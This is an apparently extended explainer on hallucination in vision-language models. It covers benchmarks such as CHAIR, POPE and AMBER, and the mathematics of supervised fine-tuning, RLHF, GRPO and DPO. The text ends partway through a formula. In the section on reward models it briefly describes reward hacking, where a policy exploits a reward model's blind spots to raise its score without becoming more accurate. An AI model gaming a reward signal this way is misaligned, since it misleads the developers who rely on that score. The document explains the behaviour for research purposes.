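# Preference Training and Supervised Fine-Tuning as Ways to Keep Vision-Language Models True to the Image

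## What ungrounded answers are and how they are measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use them to caption photographs, read charts and ask questions about what a picture shows. The answers often contain statements that the picture does not support: a bench where there is none, a red traffic light described as green, five mugs where there are four. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, and they call an answer grounded when the image supports it. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that earlier captioning systems named an absent object in between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions, depending on the system. Developers now try to train models not to hallucinate in two main ways, by giving them good answers to imitate or by giving them judgements about which answers are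 better.

### From image to text

Most open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted patches together with the user's question and writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in LLaVA, an open model family used in much of the research, the projector converts 576 lists of 1,024 numbers into 576 lists of 4,096 numbers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighbouring patches into one, so its language model gets 144 lists instead of 576.

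The language model is much larger than the image encoder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 2023 model behind much of the evidence on hallucination, the language model has 7 billion parameters and the encoder has 0.4 billion (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *AMBER*). Developers also train the language model on text before they connect it to an encoder, so it starts with strong learned associations between words. Each new word depends on the image and on the text so far, and nothing in the procedure gives the image priority when the two conflict.

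In the 2018 study, one system captioned a photograph of a plate of food as having "broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. Rohrbach and colleagues compared the error with the predictions of two helper models. The model that was given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the model that was given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Early models built on large language models made similar errors. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that about half of the objects these models hallucinated were among the ten most common in COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 types of object. Developers had built much of the models' training data from COCO.

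An image detail can be lost before it reaches the language model, or the language model can receive it and fail to use it. If the encoder drops the detail, training the language model on better answers cannot recover it. At most, such training can teach the model to answer that it cannot tell.

The evidence for loss at the projector is mixed. *Lost in Embeddings* compared each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar representations, before and after projection. In LLaVA, around half of the neighbours changed, and the model became worse at finding photographs of the same bird species. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% changed, yet the model became much better at the bird search, so rearranging the representations does not necessarily make them worse.

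Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tested the question more directly by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to detect whether the patches covering an object carried evidence of its true colour, material or shape. When the model answered wrongly, the evidence was present in an estimated 84.4% of cases for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because a probe can be wrong, they also derived cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. For these simple properties, most errors in the two models therefore come from failing to use what the encoder supplied. The experiment did not cover counting or position, which may differ. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a possible reason for the failures, which is that models use visual detail much better when they can attach a familiar name to it.

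### Kinds of error

In an existence error, the model describes an object that is not in the image. In an attribute error, it gives a real object the wrong colour, number, state or action. In a relation error, it misstates how two real objects relate to each other, such as which is in front. Most work on hallucination began with existence errors because they are the easiest to check against a list of objects.

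Errors about the image also differ from errors about the world. If a model describes the Eiffel Tower in a photograph as bright green, anyone can see the mistake by looking at the photograph. Dating the tower to 1920 is a mistake in the language model's background knowledge, and the photograph can't be used to check it. The measures below mostly concern errors about the image.

Some claims fall between the two because the image neither confirms nor rules them out. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates captions with objects that contradict the image from captions with objects that nobody could verify from it. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes a photograph with a sign that welcomes visitors to Houston, Texas. The reference answer infers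 an airport in Houston. The paper's trained model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport, which the paper presents as the more helpful answer. But Houston has a second large airport, so if the sign is the only clue, the name is a guess.

### Two ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects images, questions and good answers, written by people or by another model, and trains the vision-language model to reproduce each answer token by token. The model learns from these demonstrations what a good answer looks like, but it gets no direct signal about the mistakes it would have made itself.

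In preference optimisation, a person or an AI model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, for instance the one with fewer invented objects. Training then makes the vision-language model more likely to write answers like the preferred one and less likely to write answers like the rejected one. Some methods first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the vision-language model to write answers that score higher, while others train it on the pairs directly.

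### CHAIRi and coverage

The oldest measure of hallucination still in wide use is CHAIR, from the 2018 study. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to one of the 80 COCO types ("player" becomes "person"), and checks whether each object appears in the image's human labels or human captions. CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that name something absent from the image, and CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one such mention. Neither measures what a caption leaves out, so careful studies also report coverage, or object recall, which is the share of the objects in the image that the caption names.

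Suppose a photograph of a kitchen has eight labelled objects: a person, a table, a chair, an oven, a sink, a refrigerator, a bowl and a cup. One caption reads, "A person stands at the sink by the refrigerator, with a cup and a knife on the counter." It mentions five objects on the COCO list, but the knife is not in the photograph. Its CHAIRi is therefore one in five, or 20%, and its coverage is four in eight, or 50%. A second caption reads, "A person stands at the sink." Its CHAIRi is 0% and its coverage is 25%. The second caption scores better on CHAIRi, although it correctly names half as many of the labelled objects. Some readers would still prefer it. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted coverage or correctness.

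Repetition also lowers the rate. If the first caption had another sentence that mentioned the person twice and the sink, the refrigerator and the cup once each, it would have ten mentions, one of them false. CHAIRi would fall to 10%, even though the caption named no new object. Real captions often repeat objects. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B and four preference-trained versions of it, which named fewer objects than the original, and found that 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated a type already in the caption. Lee therefore also counts each object once per caption and computes an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of named objects that are in the image) and coverage. F1 is low if either is low. The longer kitchen caption scores 62% and the short one 40%.

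CHAIRi has other limitations. It does not score the counter in the kitchen, because counters are not among the 80 object types, and it would not penalise a caption that called a white refrigerator red. The score also depends on the wording of the prompt. The original LLaVA had a CHAIRi of 10.5% when Li, Du and colleagues asked it for a "short caption" and 18.8% when they asked for a "brief description", which produced longer captions. Comparisons between studies that use different prompts are therefore unreliable. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a newer measure, ALOHa, which uses a language model to identify objects beyond the fixed list, so its scores depend on that model's judgement.

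### AMBER, POPE and MMHal-Bench

AMBER extends the list to 337 types of object in 1,004 images, including background such as floors and carpets. The model describes each image, and its descriptions are scored on CHAIR, coverage (called Cover), the share of answers with any false object (Hal), and the share of mentioned objects that annotators had marked as likely to be imagined (Cog). AMBER also has about 14,000 yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations. The longer list makes high coverage harder to reach. In Lee's tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B covered 80.5% of the objects in a COCO sample but 51.8% on AMBER.

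AMBER's design has several limitations. Its relation questions ask only whether two objects touch. The right answer to every existence question is "no", so a model that always said "no" would get full marks on that part. The overall AMBER score averages the CHAIR result with the yes/no result and leaves out coverage, so a model can raise its score by describing less. When Wang and colleagues cut answers off at different lengths, longer answers had higher coverage but were also more likely to contain a hallucination.

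POPE, from the 2023 study by Li, Du and colleagues, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of captions. It includes six questions for each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common types, or from the types that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last set is the hardest because it tests the habit of reporting an object just because it usually appears with others in the image.

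POPE's main score is again F1, here computed on the "yes" answers. A model that always answers "yes" still scores 66.7%, as MultiModal-GPT, an early model, did on two of the three sets. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 by average F1 dropped to tenth. Many models already answered more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly, which makes it hard to distinguish between them. POPE also does not test attributes or relations.

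Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench because they found that yes/no results sometimes disagreed with a model's detailed descriptions. It has 96 open questions in eight groups, including counting, spatial relations and questions about things that are not in the picture. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 without seeing the image, using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. In a check on two models, GPT-4 and human graders agreed 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The test is small, though, with 12 questions per group, and Sun and colleagues chose questions on which one LLaVA model had hallucinated. They also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

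### Expected calibration error

The last measure, expected calibration error, compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which researchers get from its token probabilities or by asking the model to state it. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. If a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each and gets 70 right, its error is 20 percentage points.

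A low calibration error does not make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence every time has an error of zero, but the user can't tell which answers to doubt. The error also depends on the choice of bins. Long captions are hard to score this way because a caption with ten separate claims has no single confidence to put in a bin.

### The strongest models

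Most of these benchmarks date from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since, but they still make these errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 prompts that people find easy, 316 of which include an image. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four correctly four times over, the same five averaged 85.8%.

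Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% and miscounts 23%. These shares need careful interpretation because the writers kept only prompts on which some model had failed, and 58% of the prompts had an image to begin with. An AI judge assigned the causes, although a second judge put the perception share at 72%. The shares also combine results from all 18 models, and the two weakest produced a third of the wrong answers.

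On the all-variants test, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only task families and 64% to 89% on families with images. In the vision category, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. Longer reasoning barely helped in vision. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its score fell by 3.1 points on vision, compared with 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. The gap between models and people was much wider on a harder test from July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), where GPT-5.5, since superseded, solved 9 of 85 visual tasks and three people averaged 96.1%.

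Miscounts and misjudged positions are attribute and relation errors, which neither CHAIRi nor POPE can detect. AMBER tests counting only with yes/no questions, and MMHal-Bench has a dozen counting questions.

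## How the two kinds of training change a model

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to write each possible next word. Both do this in small steps that lower the loss, a single number calculated from the model's probabilities on a training example. The two methods differ in what goes into the loss. Researchers developed most of the loss formulas for text-only language models, and the same formulas apply to vision-language models with the image as an extra input.

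### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

If the tokens of a demonstration's answer are y₁, y₂ and so on, and p stands for the probability that the model gives a token, the loss is

L_SFT = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The formula adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token of the answer, based on the image, the question and the tokens before it, then reverses the sign. A token given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one given 50% adds 0.69. Training can lower the loss only by raising the probability of tokens in the demonstration.

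The loss in supervised fine-tuning does not depend on what a token means. The kitchen photograph shows a cup but no knife, and suppose a demonstration for it begins "A cup, a bowl". If the model gives "cup" a probability of 50%, the loss grows by 0.69, and it grows by the same amount if the model gives the comma 50%. The loss is also the same whether the other 50% went to "mug", which would have been harmless, or to "knife", which would have been an invented object. Probabilities sum to one, so raising "cup" pushes down the alternatives as a group, but "knife" gets no extra push for being false. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, puts several training methods into one formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training pushes each token up or down. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token.

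Weighting every word equally does more damage when the demonstration is wrong. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's original 150,000 demonstrations from captions and object positions, without access to the images, and Sun and colleagues report that some did not match the picture. Training the model to reproduce such a demonstration gives an invented object the same weight as the true words around it.

Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't train the model on its own mistakes. During training, the model continues from the demonstration's words, which are as good as the annotator made them. In use, it continues from its own words. If it mistakenly writes "a knife", it may go on to describe the blade, and no demonstration has covered that situation. Training also never marked "knife" as an error, because the model didn't generate its own text during training.

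### Reward models and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies a signal about the model's own answers, in two stages. In the first, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), to predict people's choices between two answers. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model of choice from 1952, in which the probability that a person picks the preferred answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss is

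L_RM = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten points to every answer to a question would leave the loss unchanged.

Sun and colleagues built their reward model by adding a layer to a LLaVA model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into one score for the whole answer. They trained the reward model on 10,000 human comparisons, which cost about $3,000. Annotators chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and used helpfulness to break ties.

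In the second stage the model writes answers to further questions and the reward model scores them. The model in training is known as the policy. Its objective is to

maximise: average of r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p(y) is the probability the policy gives to a whole answer, and p_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log( p(y) / p_ref(y) ) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models match and grows as the policy drifts away, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse into a few high-scoring answers. Sun and colleagues saw the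 first problem in their early experiments, where the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. A policy can exploit such failures to raise its score without becoming more accurate, which researchers call reward hacking.

Sampling words is a series of discrete choices, so a developer cannot directly calculate how a small change in the parameters would alter the score of a sampled answer. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training step makes the answer's tokens more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm, another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. Sun and colleagues therefore had to fit four networks into memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward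 model and the value model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that paper, and the group's own average serves as the expected score. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four captions of one photograph score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first caption more likely and the last one less likely. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out, the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with its peers from the same prompt. A caption with two inventions earns a positive advantage if the others have five, and if all four captions score the same, the group teaches the model nothing. The full objective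 is

maximise: average over answers i and their tokens of min( ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clipping removes any benefit from pushing a token's probability further than a fraction ε in the rewarded direction, which keeps each update small.

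### From RLHF to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can pursue the RLHF objective without a reward model and without sampling during training. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, sets out the algebra line by line. It begins by writing the objective as one average, over the policy's answers, of

r(y) − β log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

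log( p(y) / ( p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The denominator is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Its values do not sum to one over all possible answers, but dividing them by their total, Z, makes them a proper probability distribution. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, minus log Z, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

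p_best(y) = p_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, and one has a reward 0.2 higher than the other. The best policy produces the better answer 7.4 times as often as the other when β is 0.1, but only 1.2 times as often when β is 1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, which matters when the answers come from another model.

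Z is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless in practice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the need to. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( p_best(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same image and question, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. Putting the policy p in the place of p_best, and the resulting expression into the reward model's loss, gives the DPO loss:

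L_DPO = −log σ( β log( p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺) ) − β log( p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻) ) )

This is still the loss for training a reward model, except that an answer's "reward" is now β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. The expression inside σ is the margin. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each answer under the policy and one for each under the reference model.

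Each DPO step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, scaling both pushes by the same weight, σ(−margin). The weight starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the policy moves the wrong way on a pair, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. Pairs that the model has learned should therefore lose their influence, but this happens slowly when β is small. With β at 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by about 22 before the weight drops to 0.1. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with β at 0.2 on 90% of a set of 180,000 pairs and sorted the remaining 10% by how easily other models could tell the two answers apart. Throughout training, the easy held-out pairs had higher implicit rewards than the hard ones, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that standard DPO overfits to easy pairs.

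In theory, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy, but only with unlimited computation and preference data that cover every kind of answer, as Tajwar, Singh and colleagues point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). In practice, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO and GRPO keep sampling new answers as the policy changes.

### A worked example

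Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38. Such low values are normal for whole answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, 50 tokens at 45% each give a log-probability of about −40. With β at 0.1, two possible policies compare as follows.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
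|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −39 | −41 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Policy B | −42 | −46 | 0.6 | 0.437 |

Policy A has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The difference is 4, which multiplied by β gives a margin of 0.4. Policy B has lowered the preferred answer by 2 and the rejected answer by 8, for a difference of 6 and a margin of 0.6. Policy B has the lower loss, but it is only about a seventh as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer, while Policy A is 2.7 times as likely.

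The DPO loss therefore allows training to make good answers less likely, as long as bad answers become even less likely. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair, and the loss has no term for those. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, as when "A cup stands on the counter" loses probability to "There is a cup on the counter". They call it catastrophic if the answers that gain probability are much worse. For instance, a model that has learned to rank "four mugs" above "five mugs" could shift its probability to "three mugs".

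Razin and colleagues produced both kinds in text-only models with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more realistic test, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers lost probability on test data as well as on the training pairs.

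*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four possible causes of displacement: similarity between the two answers, the effects of earlier fine-tuning, limited model capacity and interference between training examples. The one-word experiments suggest that the last two are not necessary, since the models had only one example to learn. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models without the earlier fine-tuning. Their analysis points to similarity, since the preferred answer's probability tends to fall more when the two answers are closer in the model's internal representations. Some declines are also appropriate given the training data. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's probability when the answer wins comparisons more often than the model's implicit rewards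 predict, so a mediocre answer that happened to beat a terrible one can rightly lose probability.

There is less evidence from vision-language models. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied DPO with β at 0.1 to InternVL3-14B, an open model from 2025, using about 320,000 preference pairs. The implicit reward of the preferred answers rose, then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. The model's score on POPE, the yes/no test of object existence, fell from 88.48 to 86.89. They also trained a variant that reduces the downward push on the rejected answer once the margin between the two rewards is large enough. With this variant, the preferred answers' reward stayed near +10 and the model scored 89.22 on POPE. They conclude that DPO causes hallucination by lowering the probability of grounded answers.

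The preferred answers had an average implicit reward of +2, so they became more likely than they were under the reference model. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, and by that definition none occurred here on average. Results on POPE, a yes/no test, still got worse. The training pairs, which are not public, also covered text recognition and answer formatting, and either could have affected those results.

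### Whose answers, and what kind of signal

The choice between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combines two decisions, though people often describe it as one. The first is whose answers the model learns from. On-policy training uses answers sampled from the model itself, and off-policy training uses answers from another source. The second is whether the training signal only rewards good answers or contrasts them with bad ones. Tajwar and colleagues call the downward push on bad answers a negative gradient. The two decisions are independent, so there are four combinations.

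| | Rewards good answers only | Contrasts good with bad |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from another source | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations by people or GPT-4 | DPO on pairs that another model wrote |
| The model's own answers | Rejection sampling fine-tuning | GRPO, PPO, or DPO on fresh samples |

In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each question, a filter discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary supervised loss. The model learns from its own answers, but this training doesn't directly lower the probability of its wrong ones. DPO on pairs from another model does lower the probability of wrong answers, but they may be answers that the model being trained would never give.

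DPO can appear in either row because its loss does not depend on where the pairs came from. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) describes an on-policy version for vision-language models. The model writes several answers per image, a trained classifier picks the preferred and rejected ones by how likely they are to contain hallucinations, the model is trained on those pairs with DPO, and the cycle repeats. The original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues falls between the two rows. It samples both answers from the reference model, so they are the model's own when training starts but become outdated as the policy changes.

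An experiment that compares supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's captions with GRPO changes both the source of the training answers and whether training makes poor answers less likely, so it cannot show which change produced a gain. *DeepSeekMath* comes closer to separating the two, in tests of a 1.3-billion-parameter text model on mathematics. Rejection sampling with answers from the current model at first did about as well as rejection sampling with answers from the starting model, and later did clearly better. GRPO, which also pushes down poor answers, did better still. This second comparison is less clean because GRPO also used a learned reward model and took account of how good each answer was, while rejection sampling only checked whether the answer was correct.

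Tajwar and colleagues varied on-policy sampling and the negative gradient more systematically, again with text models. In one experiment the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, and training on fresher samples reached a higher reward in fewer steps. In another, it favoured answers of average length, which the model already wrote often, and the freshness of the samples made little difference. They conclude that each technique helps, and that the two help most together, when good answers are rare under the starting model. When good answers are already common, plain supervised training can be enough. Whether it is enough to reduce hallucination therefore depends largely on how often the model already gives grounded answers to the type of question being asked.

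*DeepSeekMath* also tested what reinforcement learning had changed in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model by sampling many answers per problem. After training, the majority answer was right more often, but the share of problems on which at least one sample was right did not increase. The training had made the model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. If the same holds for images, preference training can help a model that sometimes counts the mugs correctly, but will do little for one that never does.

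### Credit assignment

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, but an answer can contain a dozen claims. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of the answer led to the score. It is barely a problem in supervised fine-tuning, since every token of the demonstration is its own target. It is serious in reinforcement learning, because standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

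Suppose the model captions the kitchen photograph with "A person stands at the sink by the refrigerator, with a cup and a knife on the counter." Everything in it is true except the knife. If the knife pulls the caption's score below the group's average, giving the caption an advantage of −1.41, the training step lowers the probability of "person", "sink", "refrigerator" and "cup" with the same coefficient as "knife". A false detail can likewise gain probability if the rest of the caption is good enough to keep its score above the average.

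Over many samples these errors partly cancel. "Sink" appears in good captions as well as bad ones, while "knife" tends to appear in captions with lower scores, so on average training penalizes the false word more. This averaging is slow and noisy, and a model can improve its score more easily by naming fewer objects, because each additional object is another chance of an error that lowers the score of the whole answer. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, attribute trained models' tendency to make fewer valid claims to shared advantages and incomplete labels of what is in the image. They propose scoring each part of a sentence separately.

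PPO's value model partly solves this problem. It estimates the expected score at every point in the answer, so if the estimate dropped suddenly after "knife", training would penalize that word. But the reward model usually scores only the finished answer, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that this makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

DPO also reduces each answer to one number, the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, but a well-chosen pair can show where the error is. If two captions are identical except that the preferred one ends "with a cup" and the rejected one ends "with a knife", the words before the difference contribute equally to both sides of the margin and cancel out, so the gradient comes entirely from the last word. If the captions differ early on, matching words after that point no longer cancel exactly, because the text before them is different. Huang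 and colleagues argue that correct words that appear in both answers lose probability in this way.

Pairs that differ in one detail may also risk displacement, since Razin and colleagues found more of it when the two answers were similar. However, similarity in the model's internal representations predicted displacement, while measures based on matching words predicted it poorly. Nearly identical captions may therefore not cause displacement, and a developer would have to check the model's internal representations of them to judge the risk.

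## The view that better demonstrations are enough

On this view, hallucination is largely a data problem. A model that learns by imitation picks up the faults of its examples, so the natural remedy is to correct the examples. Supervised fine-tuning also needs far less memory than PPO, has no reward model to exploit, and lets developers inspect the answers before training on them. If this view is right, the same model trained in the same way on cleaner answers should hallucinate less, which can be tested.

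### How errors entered the early data

GPT-4 wrote the first large set of demonstrations, for LLaVA, without seeing the images. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave it several human captions of each COCO photograph and a list of boxes marking the labelled objects, and asked it to write as if it could see the picture. It produced 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions.

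One photograph shows people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. GPT-4's description places one person to the left of the vehicle, one in the middle and one on the right, all working together to pack. The bounding boxes supply the positions but do not record what each person is doing. The claim that all three are packing is a guess based on captions that mention only "people". A long description needs many such guesses, some of which will be wrong.

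Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, estimated that 28.1% of sentences in the LLaVA data mentioned an object that was not in the image, 36.0% contained a false relation and 33.7% a false attribute. These rates are rough, because other models supplied the labels. Yu and colleagues then cleaned the data automatically. They split each answer into small claims, had ChatGPT turn each claim into a question, and put the question to several vision-language models. If the models' answers agreed too little with the claim, ChatGPT removed it. The share of sentences mentioning an absent object fell to 8.3%.

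They trained two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 on the original and the cleaned data. On their version of CHAIRi, MiniGPT-4 fell from 12.0% to 5.9% and mPLUG-Owl from 10.6% to 7.6%. Both models also scored higher on MME, a set of yes/no questions about perception and reasoning, so the cleaning did not obviously reduce their ability. This is good evidence for the data view, since only the answers changed. Coverage figures would make it stronger, because the cleaned answers were about 9% shorter and some of the gain could come from naming fewer objects.

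### LRV-Instruction

Cleaning removes false statements, but it doesn't add questions about things missing from the picture. Nearly all the early examples asked about things that were there, so a model could do well by accepting whatever the question assumed. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called LRV-Instruction to fill this gap. GPT-4 again wrote the examples from text, this time with about 21 captioned regions per image, and produced more than 400,000 across 16 kinds of task. Liu and colleagues limited answers to 30 words to leave less room for invention.

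The dataset mixes ordinary questions with negative ones, which assume something false. Some negative questions mention an absent object or activity. Others give a real object the wrong attribute, such as blue trousers on a woman who is not wearing them. A third group changes a fact in a chart or news caption. For a chart of COVID-19 cases in Japan, one question asks whether it shows influenza cases in France, and the reference answer is no, followed by what the chart does show. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable, so the data still contained many errors.

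Liu and colleagues replaced only the LLaVA portion of mPLUG-Owl-7B's fine-tuning data. On MME, accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on questions whose answer is "no" and from 62% to 69% on questions whose answer is "yes". On GQA, a general test of visual question answering, the score rose from 41% to 64%. On POPE, the trained model got 86% right on the random set, 73% on the set of common objects and 65% on the hardest set. The last result is modest, because answering "yes" every time would score 50% on that set.

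Short answers to pointed questions may not prepare a model to write long captions. When Yu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on LRV-Instruction, its object score was 10.0%, compared with 12.0% with the original LLaVA data and 5.9% with their own cleaned version (lower is better). Its attribute errors rose from 10.1% to 13.6%, and GPT-4 judged its descriptions less detailed. Yu and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, but mPLUG-Owl showed the same rise in attribute errors.

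### The decision to stop

Even an entirely correct demonstration can do harm. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) argues that many training captions describe more than the model can make out, and that imitating them teaches it to keep writing after it has described everything it can see.

A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token, which is assigned a probability at every position, just as ordinary words are. Suppose the model has described everything it can make out in the kitchen photograph, and it gives the end token a probability of 40% and the word "There" 30%. The demonstration continues with "There is a small cup", so the ordinary loss raises the probability of "There" and lowers the probability of the alternatives, including the end token. After thousands of such steps, the model continues where it would have stopped, and it can base what it adds only on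 its expectations about kitchens.

Yue and colleagues tested whether a model's tendency to end its caption depends on the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B became more likely to end its caption when they covered photographs with noise, and less likely when they attached a second, unrelated photograph or hid the first 30 tokens of the caption from the model. The model therefore seems to compare the caption so far with the image, which makes this tendency worth preserving.

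Their selective loss does this with a small change. If z is the model's raw score for each token, the probability of the demonstration's next word y becomes

p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over every token j except the end token

In the kitchen example, "There" now has a probability of 30/60, or 50%, and the training step no longer lowers the end token's probability. Where the demonstration ends, the ordinary loss applies and raises that probability.

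One pass over the LLaVA data with this loss cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRi from 15.4% to 11.3% and its CHAIRs from 50.0% to 36.8%. Coverage fell from 77.1% to 74.3%, and captions became about a quarter shorter. Further training on the same kind of data with the ordinary loss left hallucination near its original level. Hallucinations made up 72% of the objects that disappeared from the captions. Truncating captions or penalising length gave a worse trade-off between errors and coverage. A smaller run, on the detailed captions alone, took about 0.6 hours on eight GPUs.

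The second experiment kept the ordinary loss and changed the data. Yue and colleagues scored each training example by

harm = −Σ log(1 − p_end) + log p_end(final)

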